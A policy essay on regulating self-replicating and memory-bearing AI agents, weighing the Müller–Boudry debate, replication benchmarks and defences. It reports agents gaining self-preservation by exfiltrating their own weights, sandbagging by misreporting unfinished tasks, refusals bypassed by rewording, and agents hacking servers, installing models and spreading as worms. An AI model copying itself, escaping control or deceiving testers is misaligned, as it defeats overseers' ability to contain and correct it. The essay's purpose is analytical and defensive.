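Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect control on an evolving population favours the variants that can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. This step in the argument matters most for regulation. Suppose a million copies of a rogue program are running and 100 of them have a change that helps them hide. A clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, leaving about 10,000 ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones. This raises the hidden share from 0.01% to 0.5%. If the survivors multiply back to a million in the same proportions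 and defenders repeat the clean-up, the hidden share reaches 20%, and after a third round it reaches 93%.

This result depends on new copies inheriting the survivor's changes. If every new copy started from the original program instead, hidden copies would stay rare however often the defenders cleaned up. Proposals against evolvable AI therefore cover both copying and what copies inherit.

Müller and colleagues conclude that the reproduction of AI systems must stay under centralised human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control "needs to be absolute and complete", but no government has absolute control over any kind of software. Partial control would still help, since the first clean-up in the example removed 99% of the copies, but it would help less with each round.

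### Domesticated or feral

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this picture doesn't fit the AI that exists. He first made the case with Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection would make AI selfish. The paper accepts that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in success. But aeroplanes meet them too, since designs vary, new models descend from old ones, and failed designs leave the market. Competition has still made flying safer, because passengers and regulators selected for safety.

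Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness evolves when selection is blind and the evolving things control their own reproduction. AI developers have some foresight, and they decide which models to keep. AI systems are therefore better compared to domesticated animals, which people have bred for docility.

Boudry responded to the PNAS paper in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, which Quillette published in May 2026, and PNAS later published a shorter version. A test case in the dispute is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because researchers chose the programming tasks used as tests, and the scores largely determine which agents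 have descendants.

Müller and colleagues had anticipated the comparison with livestock. A cow bred for more milk gets no better at escaping, they argue, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program acts only on a chessboard. Getting better at chess gives it no way to evade people, whereas an AI that gets better at writing code and using computers might gain one.

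Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about models whose weights anyone can download. They say that such models are so easy to copy and modify, and that so many people do so for so many reasons, that the result resembles ecology more than farming. For example, some users will favour models that evade filters. Boudry compares this to medieval crops and dog breeds, which thousands of people shaped without any central plan. He argues that if someone breeds a model for a harmful purpose, the harm comes from that person's intentions, not from blind evolution. This distinction matters for predicting whether AI will become selfish by accident, but it matters less to a regulator, who would want to stop a model bred to evade filters in either case.

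Müller and colleagues replied in PNAS in July. Besides appealing to precaution, they argue that breeding can fail even when people control it, because as AI systems become more complex, testers can judge them only by their outward behaviour, and these tests are likely to miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that a system able to deceive people could gain leverage over them and use it to obtain further abilities, including replication with inherited changes. They also cite recent replication experiments as a sign that the danger is near, whereas their April paper had described known agents as incapable of full self-replication.

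Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders managed for millennia while judging animals only by outward traits. He also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense, because a model's survival doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. But breeders sometimes got unpleasant surprises. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A failure in a widely used AI model could affect far more people than a bad potato does, possibly millions at once.

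The two sides disagree much less about policy. Boudry wants to ban the release of self-replicating agents into the wild, and he thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape, by accident or through malice. He doesn't expect this to end the world. He compares it to the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which defenders have always caught up before every machine was infected, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. His objection weakens the case for urgent and sweeping rules, but the first premise is still a reason to forbid uncontrolled replication.

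Some disaster scenarios don't involve natural selection. In one, a sufficiently intelligent system protects itself and gathers resources because doing so helps with almost any goal. In another, an AI system redesigns itself so fast that nobody can respond. Boudry thinks both are unlikely. If he is wrong about either, a single system in one company's data centre could be dangerous without ever replicating, and a rule against evolving lineages would apply too late or not at all.

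### Harm from a single conversation

Much ordinary misuse of AI, such as political persuasion, needs neither lasting memory nor self-copying. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and assigned 3,160 registered voters in three US states to different versions of it after four weeks of ordinary use. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

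The single conversation moved opinion on a proposed $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by one point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A more sensitive three-question scale detected a small effect.

A chat service that forgets everything when the user closes the window could be more persuasive than one that remembers. Its operator would start as many instances as needed to reach a million people, so a ban on AI systems copying themselves would not apply.

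But Velez and colleagues think such experiments overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make people sit through a political argument. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the covert group never encountered the topic. The same caution applies to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

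The comparison doesn't show that memory is harmless either. The covert chatbot devoted a median of 54 words to basic income in conversations that mentioned it, against 212 words in the open argument. The experiment therefore compared brief covert arguments with a long open one and did not isolate the effect of memory.

Hacking is a clearer case, because an attacker whose AI model breaks into a network in a single run, as both Astra models did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, doesn't need a system that remembers earlier runs. Instructions for making a weapon are just as dangerous if the chatbot has no memory of giving them. A government that relied on feature limits would need other rules for these harms, including rules based on capability.

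### Thresholds a court could apply

The second premise is about legal definitions. Some proposed bans define the forbidden AI by its result, for example as AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, a lawyer argues that such a ban could not take effect until the harm had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. She thinks the law should instead forbid measurable precursors and hold developers liable for breaking it, whatever they intended. She also warns that companies facing a vague rule would hire lawyers to find its grey areas and treat any fines as a business expense.

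Her model is nuclear arms control. She says nuclear treaties work because they set thresholds instead of banning "whatever weapons might end humanity". These thresholds include zero explosive yield in tests, 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

Only the first of these thresholds, on test explosions, is a prohibition in the sense she needs. The others are closer to triggers for review by inspectors or export officials. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the plutonium and uranium figures to plan its inspections, and a country may lawfully hold much larger amounts under inspection. The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting countries that is not a treaty.

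The analogy also supports capability limits and compute caps at least as well as feature limits. The lawyer suggests that an AI ban might forbid, for example, autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception. She means the demonstrated ability to do these things, so a regulator would have to test for it and face all the problems of capability tests. Plutonium is an ingredient that inspectors can weigh, and its nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, which she regards as a blunt proxy that companies would learn to get around.

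Her examples can become feature limits if the law concerns what a system is set up to do instead of what it is able to do. Finding out whether an agent can copy itself to a new server requires an experiment, and the result depends on the tester's skill. The operator's records show whether the agent holds the password to an account that rents servers. Neither check replaces the other, because an agent without a password might steal one.

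### Five properties of an evolving system

Rana and Singh offer the most developed scheme of this second kind. They welcome the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but think regulators cannot use it until someone turns it into thresholds. They would have developers assess whether the whole system around a model, including its scaffold, contains a working evolutionary loop. The assessment covers five properties:

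- **Copying:** the system replicates or creates new instances on its own.
- **Inheritance:** prompts, memories, tools, code or small sets of added weights persist and pass to later versions.
- **Variation:** the system changes through rewriting, further training, merging with other models or making new tools.
- **Selection:** some versions do better than others because of rewards, test scores, user engagement, sales or success at evading controls.
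- **Access:** the system can act on the outside world through a browser, a command line, cloud services, robots or an institution's procedures.

Rana and Singh consider this urgent because agents with several of these properties already exist. They cite Continual Harness, a 2026 project in which an agent revised its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run. The project's researchers could also update the underlying model without restarting the environment.

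The three imaginary products from the first section, which all run on one model, show how the assessment would work. In this example, the assistant can write notes but cannot otherwise act outside its conversations.

| Property | Chat service | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | no | no | yes |
| Inheritance | no | yes, through its notes | only until the job ends |
| Variation | no | yes, when it rewrites its notes | only within a job |
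| Selection | yes, through sales | yes, through sales | yes, through sales |
| Access | no | no | yes, through its cloud account |

None of the three products has a lasting evolutionary loop. A fourth product that combined the assistant's permanent notes with the agent's cloud account would have one, even if its model were no more capable.

The table also shows why proposals concentrate on copying and inheritance. Every commercial product faces some selection because customers keep what they like, so a rule against selection would cover all of them. Variation is nearly as common. Copying and inheritance are rarer, and removing either one stops the loop.

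To address inheritance, Rana and Singh propose lineage records. The developer of a high-impact agent would log each version of its prompts, memories, tools, added weights and settings, so that an investigator could trace a harmful trait to the version where it began. Each variant would also carry a revocable digital signature. The scheme forbids agents to acquire cloud resources or deploy themselves. It also requires isolated execution, independent logs of risky actions, and tests of whether the system complies with shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

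Most of these requirements concern permissions and records, but the scheme still relies on some testing. The shutdown tests measure behaviour, and a system that recognised a test could behave well until it ended.

Words such as "autonomous" and "unsupervised" will cause disputes as well. Suppose an operator approves a job and the agent then starts ten copies of itself to finish it. The operator could argue that approving the job covered the copies, and a prosecutor could argue that nobody approved them. The law would have to specify whether the operator must approve each copy, a maximum number of copies, or only the task.

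Other proposals can easily end up relying on the judgments about danger that their definitions were meant to avoid. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes regulating agents by how far they operate on their own, because training compute alone is not enough. An inspector could count the steps an agent takes without a person. But the proposal calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" when it involves low existential risk, so someone must still estimate that risk.

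Ecology might supply better measures. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derived three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. The simplest quantity in such models is the average number of successors each individual leaves. If each copy of a program starts an average of 1.1 new copies before someone deletes it, 100 copies become about 260 after ten generations, whereas at 0.9 they fall to about 35. Regulators could measure this rate without judging the program's intelligence, but only after copying has begun, which is too late for a rule intended to prevent it.

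Müller and colleagues' point about outward behaviour gives some support to the third premise, that inspectors can observe the features. If behavioural tests will miss rare failures, it helps to check things that don't depend on how the system behaves that day, such as its passwords, stored files and server bills. This works only for features that leave such traces, and only where inspectors can see the records.

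### What users and companies would lose

Boudry mainly objects that the precautionary principle counts a technology's harms but leaves out what people lose without it. He cites nuclear power, where he thinks excessive caution led people to burn more fossil fuels, causing tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. He accepts that a risk could be catastrophic enough to outweigh great benefits. The fourth premise, that AI would remain useful without the restricted features, is meant to avoid a choice between preventing such a risk and keeping the benefits.

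Many uses of AI, such as translating a letter, explaining a medical term or fixing a short program, require neither lasting memory nor replication. A company could also keep improving its model and releasing new versions every few months, as long as people carried out the training and decided on each release.

Lasting memory is harder to give up. Without it, a customer who uses the assistant for a year-long project must explain the project again in every session, and the assistant may repeat approaches that have already failed. Velez and colleagues faced a small version of this problem. They worried that people who already used another AI would find it a burden to switch to the new chatbot, so they asked these people to bring a document, written by their old assistant, describing their preferences.

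That document also suggests a compromise. A rule could allow memories that the user can read, edit and delete, but forbid the system to pass them to new copies without approval. The user would keep most of the convenience. The rule would mainly burden products in which many agents learn from one another's work, such as a customer service system that shares a new solution with every instance.

The burden of restricting copying depends on what counts as a copy. Popular services start and stop instances automatically as demand changes, and no company could have a person approve each one. A workable rule would exempt instances that the operator's ordinary software starts and cover those that the AI system itself decides to start. Even this rule would affect a common way of using agents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that recruit other AIs as assistants, in effect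 running a team of experts, and lists this among the things that make agents useful.

An agent that can divide a job into ten one-hour parts needs ten hours working alone and one hour with ten instances. Banning extra instances would make the customer wait nine hours longer, while requiring a person to approve them might add ten minutes. The delay would grow if each instance requested helpers of its own, and operators would then be tempted to approve large numbers in advance, which would leave the rule with little effect.

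The AI researcher Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, describes systems in which dozens of models start on demand, do short-lived tasks and cooperate "with no persistent, unified entity". This is good evidence that complex work doesn't require one system that remembers everything. But a strict rule on copying would obstruct such systems, because they work by constantly starting new instances. Limits on memory may therefore be much less disruptive than limits on copying, and a developer who gave up one feature might depend more heavily on the other.

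Researchers would also lose the benefits of evolutionary methods, which find solutions that engineers would not have thought of. In the AutoML-Zero experiment, short programs built from basic mathematical operations evolved until they had rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. Müller and colleagues want to keep such benefits, and their proposals would be compatible with breeding in a closed laboratory. They would require human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself, and they would treat added weights and merged models as genetic material whose origin someone must record and review.

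The demand for absolute control over reproduction may restrict open models most. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy, alter and merge them without asking, and nobody keeps a complete record. Absolute control would be very hard to combine with that freedom. A government that took the demand literally would have to stop the publication of capable models, or at least of those that could run a self-copying agent, and it would need capability tests to identify them.

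The ban that Boudry accepts, on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, would do almost no economic harm because hardly any legitimate business depends on releasing them. But it would still allow the assistant's notes and the agent's cloud account, and a single product could combine the two. Extending the ban to that product would give more protection against accidents, but it would also begin to take away features that paying customers use.

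## Replication: definitions, evidence and limits

Boudry would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, although he thinks other researchers overstate how soon AI will start to evolve by itself. A legislature that wanted to follow him would have to define replication, and people use the word for four different activities:

- A person copies a weights file. Companies do this to back up their models, and members of the public do it when they download an open model. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips.
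- An operator starts more instances of a model, usually through software that responds automatically to demand.
- An agent starts sub-agents, which are helpers that each take on part of its job. They normally run under the operator's account and stop when the job ends.
- An AI system replicates autonomously, meaning that it obtains computing resources and starts a working copy of itself without a person approving that step.

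Autonomous replication differs from ordinary copying in who controls the copies. A company that runs more instances of its chat service, or lets an agent start helpers, knows where they are and can switch them off. If an agent installs a copy of itself on a stranger's server, the copy may exist without anyone knowing.

Copies can also be more or less complete. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the non-profit Palisade Research, defines copying as the transfer of an agent's weights, its scaffold and the prompt that contains its instructions. An agent could instead copy only the scaffold and prompt, and the copy would send its requests to the same hosted model. Such a copy needs only a cheap computer, but the company that hosts the model can disable it by closing the account. A copy with its own weights needs much better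 hardware, and no company can switch it off remotely.

### Three ways to word a ban

The simplest ban would prohibit copying any advanced AI model without a licence. It would cover much of what an AI company does with its computers. Every backup is a copy, and so is every set of weights that a company loads onto another group of chips to spread users' requests over many machines. A student who downloaded an open model to study it would also need a licence.

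A narrower draft might say that an AI system must not start a copy of itself. The student would not break this rule, because a person made that copy. But a court that used Sun and colleagues' broad definition of an AI system could decide that a company's load-balancing software is part of the system, which would then routinely start copies of itself. The rule would also forbid sub-agents. Yet it would not stop an AI model from breaking into a server and installing a different model there, which happened repeatedly in Palisade's experiments.

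A better draft would focus on where the copy runs. It might prohibit an AI system from installing or starting any AI model or agent on machines its operator has not assigned to it, unless someone with authority over those machines approves.

| Event | "Copying requires a licence" | "Must not start a copy of itself" | "Only on assigned machines" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company makes a nightly backup | restricted | allowed | allowed |
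| Software starts instances to meet demand | restricted | arguably banned | allowed |
| Person downloads an open model | restricted | allowed | allowed |
| Agent starts ten helpers on its operator's machines | depends on whether the weights are already loaded | banned | allowed |
| Agent installs its own weights on a server it broke into | restricted | banned | banned |
| Agent installs another model on such a server | restricted | allowed | banned |

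The word "assigned" leaves a gap in the third draft, because the agent from the first section's example would comply if its operator had assigned it every machine its cloud account could rent. The law could close that gap by requiring operators to set a maximum number of instances, a budget and an end date.

Breaking into a server is already a crime in most countries, so a ban on installing AI on a hacked server adds little against someone who releases a malicious agent on purpose. But a legal duty to set such limits would let a regulator act against a careless operator before any agent had copied itself.

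### Testing the steps one at a time

How urgent such a rule is depends on whether AI systems can replicate. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of tests that divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. *RepliBench* contains 86 tasks in 20 families. In one task the model had to sign up for a cloud account, and in another it had to set up a copy of itself that could set up another copy. The institute simulated outside services such as banks and cloud providers where it could.

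The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine of them on the hardest versions of the tasks. The scores use a generous measure, pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts would reach 50% on this measure.

Models did well at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed completely at an identity check that required a selfie and a matching fake identity card. They also struggled to set up lasting copies and to get weights past realistic security. AISI expected the identity result to go out of date quickly because image generators had improved since it ran the tests.

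AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models were still weakest at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. These figures predate GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and both Astra models, so they are now useful mainly as history.

AISI designed RepliBench to support the conclusion that a model probably cannot replicate if it cannot do the separate steps. Success on each step doesn't show that a model can replicate, because a real attempt must complete every step in sequence. If four independent steps each had a 60% chance of success, all four would succeed only 13% of the time. Even low scores must be interpreted carefully, because some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others reported finishing tasks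 that they had not started.

### Testing the whole chain

Other researchers tested replication from start to finish, though at first without requiring a break-in. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested thirty models from eight families. Each model could use a computer's command line through a scaffold and already had access to the machine that would receive the copy. In the best-known result, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, copied itself in 70% of trials.

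In Palisade's study, published in May 2026, the agent also had to break into the second machine, which ran a web application with one deliberate security flaw. The researchers ran the test over 1,000 times, each time telling an agent to get in and install a working AI system there. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests.

The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so in these tests they installed the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B. The Qwen models installed copies of themselves.

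| Model in control | Model installed | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 33% | 27% |

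Air and colleagues report rates that exclude refusals as their main results. This is the right choice for measuring ability, because rewording the request often got around a refusal. But GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, which prevented many copies.

The most striking figure, 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, measures how well one model can install another. Qwen3.6-27B is the clearer case of self-replication, and it needed only one A100 chip. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both had a 33% success rate, but their 48 and 36 runs are too few to show that they are equally good. Either model's true rate could plausibly be as low as 20% or nearly as high as 50%.

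Most of the progress between model generations was in copying rather than hacking. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it got the weights onto the target in only eight and had a working model in two. Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in but far better at the steps that followed. It had gained ordinary skills, such as moving very large files and installing software. Customers pay for these skills, so developers want their models to have them, and removing the ability to replicate would be costly. A rule on where agents may install software would not require developers to remove these skills.

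Copies could also make further copies. In one trial, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy exploited a different flaw and started the next one without human help. The researchers ended the trial after three copies. This one trial shows a chain is possible, but not that chains usually succeed. In a larger set of runs with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

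The population would grow only if each copy left more than one working successor on average. To do that, each copy would have to attack more than three suitable machines at a success rate of 33%, or about 17 at 6%.

Palisade supplied those machines. The researchers gave the agent the target's address, made sure the target had suitable chips, and left a login where an attacker could find it, which is rare in real web applications. The targets had no active defences, such as software that detects intruders. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and have suitable chips.

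Both Astra models got into the Zero Energy network without a planted flaw, which weakens one of these caveats. But that network, too, was undefended, and the test did not involve installing a copy of anything. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the full results.

### Worms and household devices

A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so they stop spreading once people repair the flaws those attacks rely on. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open model to work out a new attack for each machine it encounters.

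They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. On average the worm gained a high level of control over 23 machines and copied itself to 20, or 62% of the network. Some lines of copies reached a seventh generation. Machines without powerful chips sent their requests to infected machines that had them, so even small devices could help the worm spread. It also exploited three flaws published after the model's training ended.

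*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment "stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation". The researchers chose not to make the worm stealthy, and they introduced the flaws themselves. Dividing a network into parts, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and repairing flaws would still obstruct such a worm.

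In October 2026 Anthropic published tests on much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, argue that small models may be months away from spreading across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes the two main experiments. In one, researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, and it ran slowly. In the other, they placed a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated such devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed single steps but could not combine them.

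Anthropic's researchers expected that small models, if they kept improving at their past rate, would catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The researchers estimated that the number of infected devices would then double every few days. With a doubling time of three days, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two months, assuming that nobody intervened and vulnerable devices didn't run out.

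Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had set up the experiment to succeed. Their own software launched the AI, they told it to spread, and the target machines required no password. He is right that the experiment provides little evidence about breaking in, but it does provide evidence about what a model can do once it is in, which was the harder part for several of the models Palisade tested.

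When small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a new copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Copies can therefore get better at copying without any change to their weights, which is one of the conditions for evolvable AI. This matters for rules that cover both copying and inheritance.

### Ability and inclination

In all these experiments, people told the AI to spread. The evidence is mixed on whether a system would try without such an instruction. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests up to 2025.

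Some models do try to replicate under particular conditions that researchers create. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and others in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure, after the researchers had given them access to a cluster of machines. Whether this was autonomous replication is debatable, because an agent that handles excess work by starting more copies of itself on machines it is allowed to use is doing much the same as load-balancing software. In another experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing how its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

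A malicious person can instruct an AI system to replicate, so regulators need not wait for proof that AI systems want to. The operator's intent also affects which rules would help. Limits on an agent's permissions and budget restrain it when its operator is careless or mistaken, but not when the operator wants it to spread.

Company policies give replication less weight than they once did. Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases. A legal limit would therefore add to what these companies have promised.

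### Four places to stop a copy

Securing the weights prevents an agent from making a complete copy of a closed model. Developers can encrypt the file, restrict who may read it and monitor what leaves their data centres. Larger files also take longer to send, which gives security staff more time to notice. The file for Qwen3.5-122B takes up 119 gigabytes and would take about 16 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Nolan reports that some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion weights. At the same number of bytes per weight, a model with 5 trillion weights would take about 11 hours to send.

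The weights remain vulnerable because the machines that run the model must be able to read them. An employee could leak them, or an agent working on the company's own servers might gain access to them. Securing the weights also doesn't stop an agent from installing a different AI system. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 never accessed its own weights, but it installed a working AI system on most of its targets.

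Cloud companies could check their customers' identities before renting out powerful chips, as banks do before opening accounts. This would obstruct an agent that tried to rent servers under a false name. The checks work only if companies can detect fake documents, and AISI already doubted in 2025 that this would remain possible. An agent could also find a person to open the account, or use its operator's account, which has already passed the check. Identity checks have no effect on an agent that breaks into machines instead of renting them, as the agents did in the Palisade and Toronto experiments.

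Rana and Singh propose banning agents from buying computing resources, which would stop agents from getting them through the operator's account. An operator can comply by giving the agent no payment details and no permission to rent machines. But many companies want agents to manage their servers, which includes renting more when a website gets busy. If the law allows purchases up to a limit that a person has set, its effect depends on how high that limit is. An agent could also get computing power without buying it, for example by using a free trial or persuading a colleague of its operator to start a program. And someone who released a worm on purpose would ignore the rule.

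Signing schemes deal with copies that already exist. Each authorised instance would carry a digital certificate that its developer or operator had signed with a secret key. Cloud companies and online services would check the certificate before they ran the instance or answered its requests, and the issuer could revoke it. A rogue copy might take the certificate with it, so the issuer would need to tie it to a particular chip or make it expire quickly, for example after an hour.

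Signing models works only where someone checks the signatures. A worm on a hijacked server would not check its own, and today's AI chips run whatever model their owner loads. Banks, cloud companies and other services that took part in the scheme could still use signatures to shut out a rogue copy. To stop it from running at all, manufacturers would have to build chips that run only signed models, and the chips already in use could still run unsigned ones for years.

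### Models that anyone can download

All four limits depend on some company controlling the model or the machines. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has to steal them. In some runs of Air and colleagues' experiment, the agent, most often Claude Opus 4.6, downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website without being prompted to, instead of copying them from the first machine.

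Publishing a model also weakens signing, because people who run the model on their own computers can delete the software's certificate check. They can also remove safety training by training the model further. Guan and colleagues call centralised controls, such as a company's power to refuse or limit requests, "structurally irrelevant" to a worm that brings its own model.

Identity checks are still somewhat useful. Few computers outside data centres can run a large open model, so a replicator using such a model would have to rent chips or find them on poorly defended servers. Careful cloud companies could make both harder. This protection weakens as smaller models improve, and it would mostly disappear if the model could run on television boxes. Zhou and Freeman point out that such a replicator would have no central point that anyone could shut off.

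Limits on closed models can still give people time to prepare. AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in 2025. It calls the delay before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widespread an "adaptation buffer". During those months, people can repair flaws and replace insecure devices. A government could extend the buffer by restricting the publication of future models, but it could not recall Qwen3.6-27B, which has already copied itself in an experiment.

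Defending the machines works against both open and closed models, but it requires speed. Replication leaves traces, such as very large file transfers and chips that suddenly become busy, but legitimate AI work leaves the same traces. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, while each copy in their experiments took 30 to 60 minutes. Anthropic, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), advises making systems harder to infect and preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay".

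### Weakened bacteria as a precedent

Governments have restricted replication before so that research could continue. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources). They feared that bacteria carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and multiply. Scientists discussed the danger at a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976.

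The guidelines prohibited a few experiments and allowed most others under containment. Some of the containment was physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. For riskier experiments the NIH also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. No more than one in 100 million cells was supposed to preserve the foreign DNA there. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues at the University of Alabama built a strain, χ1776, that could not make a proper cell wall unless researchers fed it a particular chemical. Bile, which is present in the human gut, also killed it.

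Researchers could then study many genes that worried people, because the restriction applied to the organism's ability to live and multiply elsewhere. The AI equivalent would be an agent that stops working unless its operator keeps renewing a certificate. Developers could make the agent as capable as they liked, as long as it could not run elsewhere.

The comparison between weakened bacteria and AI agents fails in several places. Biologists did not need their bacteria to survive in a sewer, so weakening them made the work less convenient but did little other harm (χ1776 grew slowly and was awkward to work with), whereas many customers want AI agents because they can act on the open internet. The bacteria's weakness was also hard to undo, because it came from several separate genetic changes, but a programmer with the weights can remove a certificate check in minutes, and a capable agent might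 do it unaided.

The NIH also had leverage over the people it regulated because it funded much of the research and could withdraw the money. Companies mostly followed the guidelines voluntarily, and nobody stood to profit from an escape. By contrast, open models are on the computers of people who receive no grants, and criminals already make money from programs that spread.

The NIH then relaxed its rules, starting in the late 1970s, as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than people had feared. In contrast, the evidence so far suggests that the risk from AI replication is growing. One family of models improved from 6% to 81% within a year on Palisade's test.

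Among today's AI systems, the largest closed models most resemble χ1776. They cannot run outside a data centre, much as the bacteria could not live without their chemical. This dependence is an accident of their size, and it gives less protection each year, even if nobody tries to remove it, because smaller models keep acquiring the abilities of larger ones.

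## Memory: definitions, evidence and limits

An AI system can change over months of use, even if it never copies itself, as it collects notes about its work and the people it works for. A legislature that wanted to restrict this would first have to decide which kinds of memory to cover, because AI systems keep information in at least five places.

Nobody can look up a particular fact in a model's weights, and methods for removing one are unreliable. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) notes that people have sometimes recovered information researchers thought they had deleted from a model.

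A model's context is the text it is currently working on, including the conversation so far, any documents the user has added, and the operator's standing instructions. The scaffold can save notes and files and load them into the context of a later session.

A model produces large arrays of intermediate numbers as it processes text. Companies often store these for a short time so the model doesn't have to process the same text twice, and some experimental systems carry them forward in place of written notes. Engineers can copy or delete the numbers but can't reliably interpret them.

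Finally, information that continual learning adds to the weights is as hard to read or remove as anything learned in the original training, and the developer may never have seen it.

| Where the information is | How long it lasts | Who can read it | Who can erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from training | as long as someone keeps the file | nobody, directly | the developer can withdraw the model but not reliably remove one fact |
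| Context | until the session ends | the operator, and the user except for hidden instructions | the user or operator, by ending the session |
| Notes and files | until someone deletes them | anyone with access to the folder | the operator, usually the user, and often the agent |
| Internal states | usually seconds to hours | nobody, reliably | the operator |
| Weights changed by continual learning | until someone restores an older version | nobody, directly | the operator, who would also lose everything else learned since that version |

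Companies also keep transcripts of conversations, for example to investigate complaints. An archived transcript would count as persistent memory only if the system read it again or someone trained a model on it, because otherwise it would not affect later behaviour. This exception is useful because investigators need records of what a system did.

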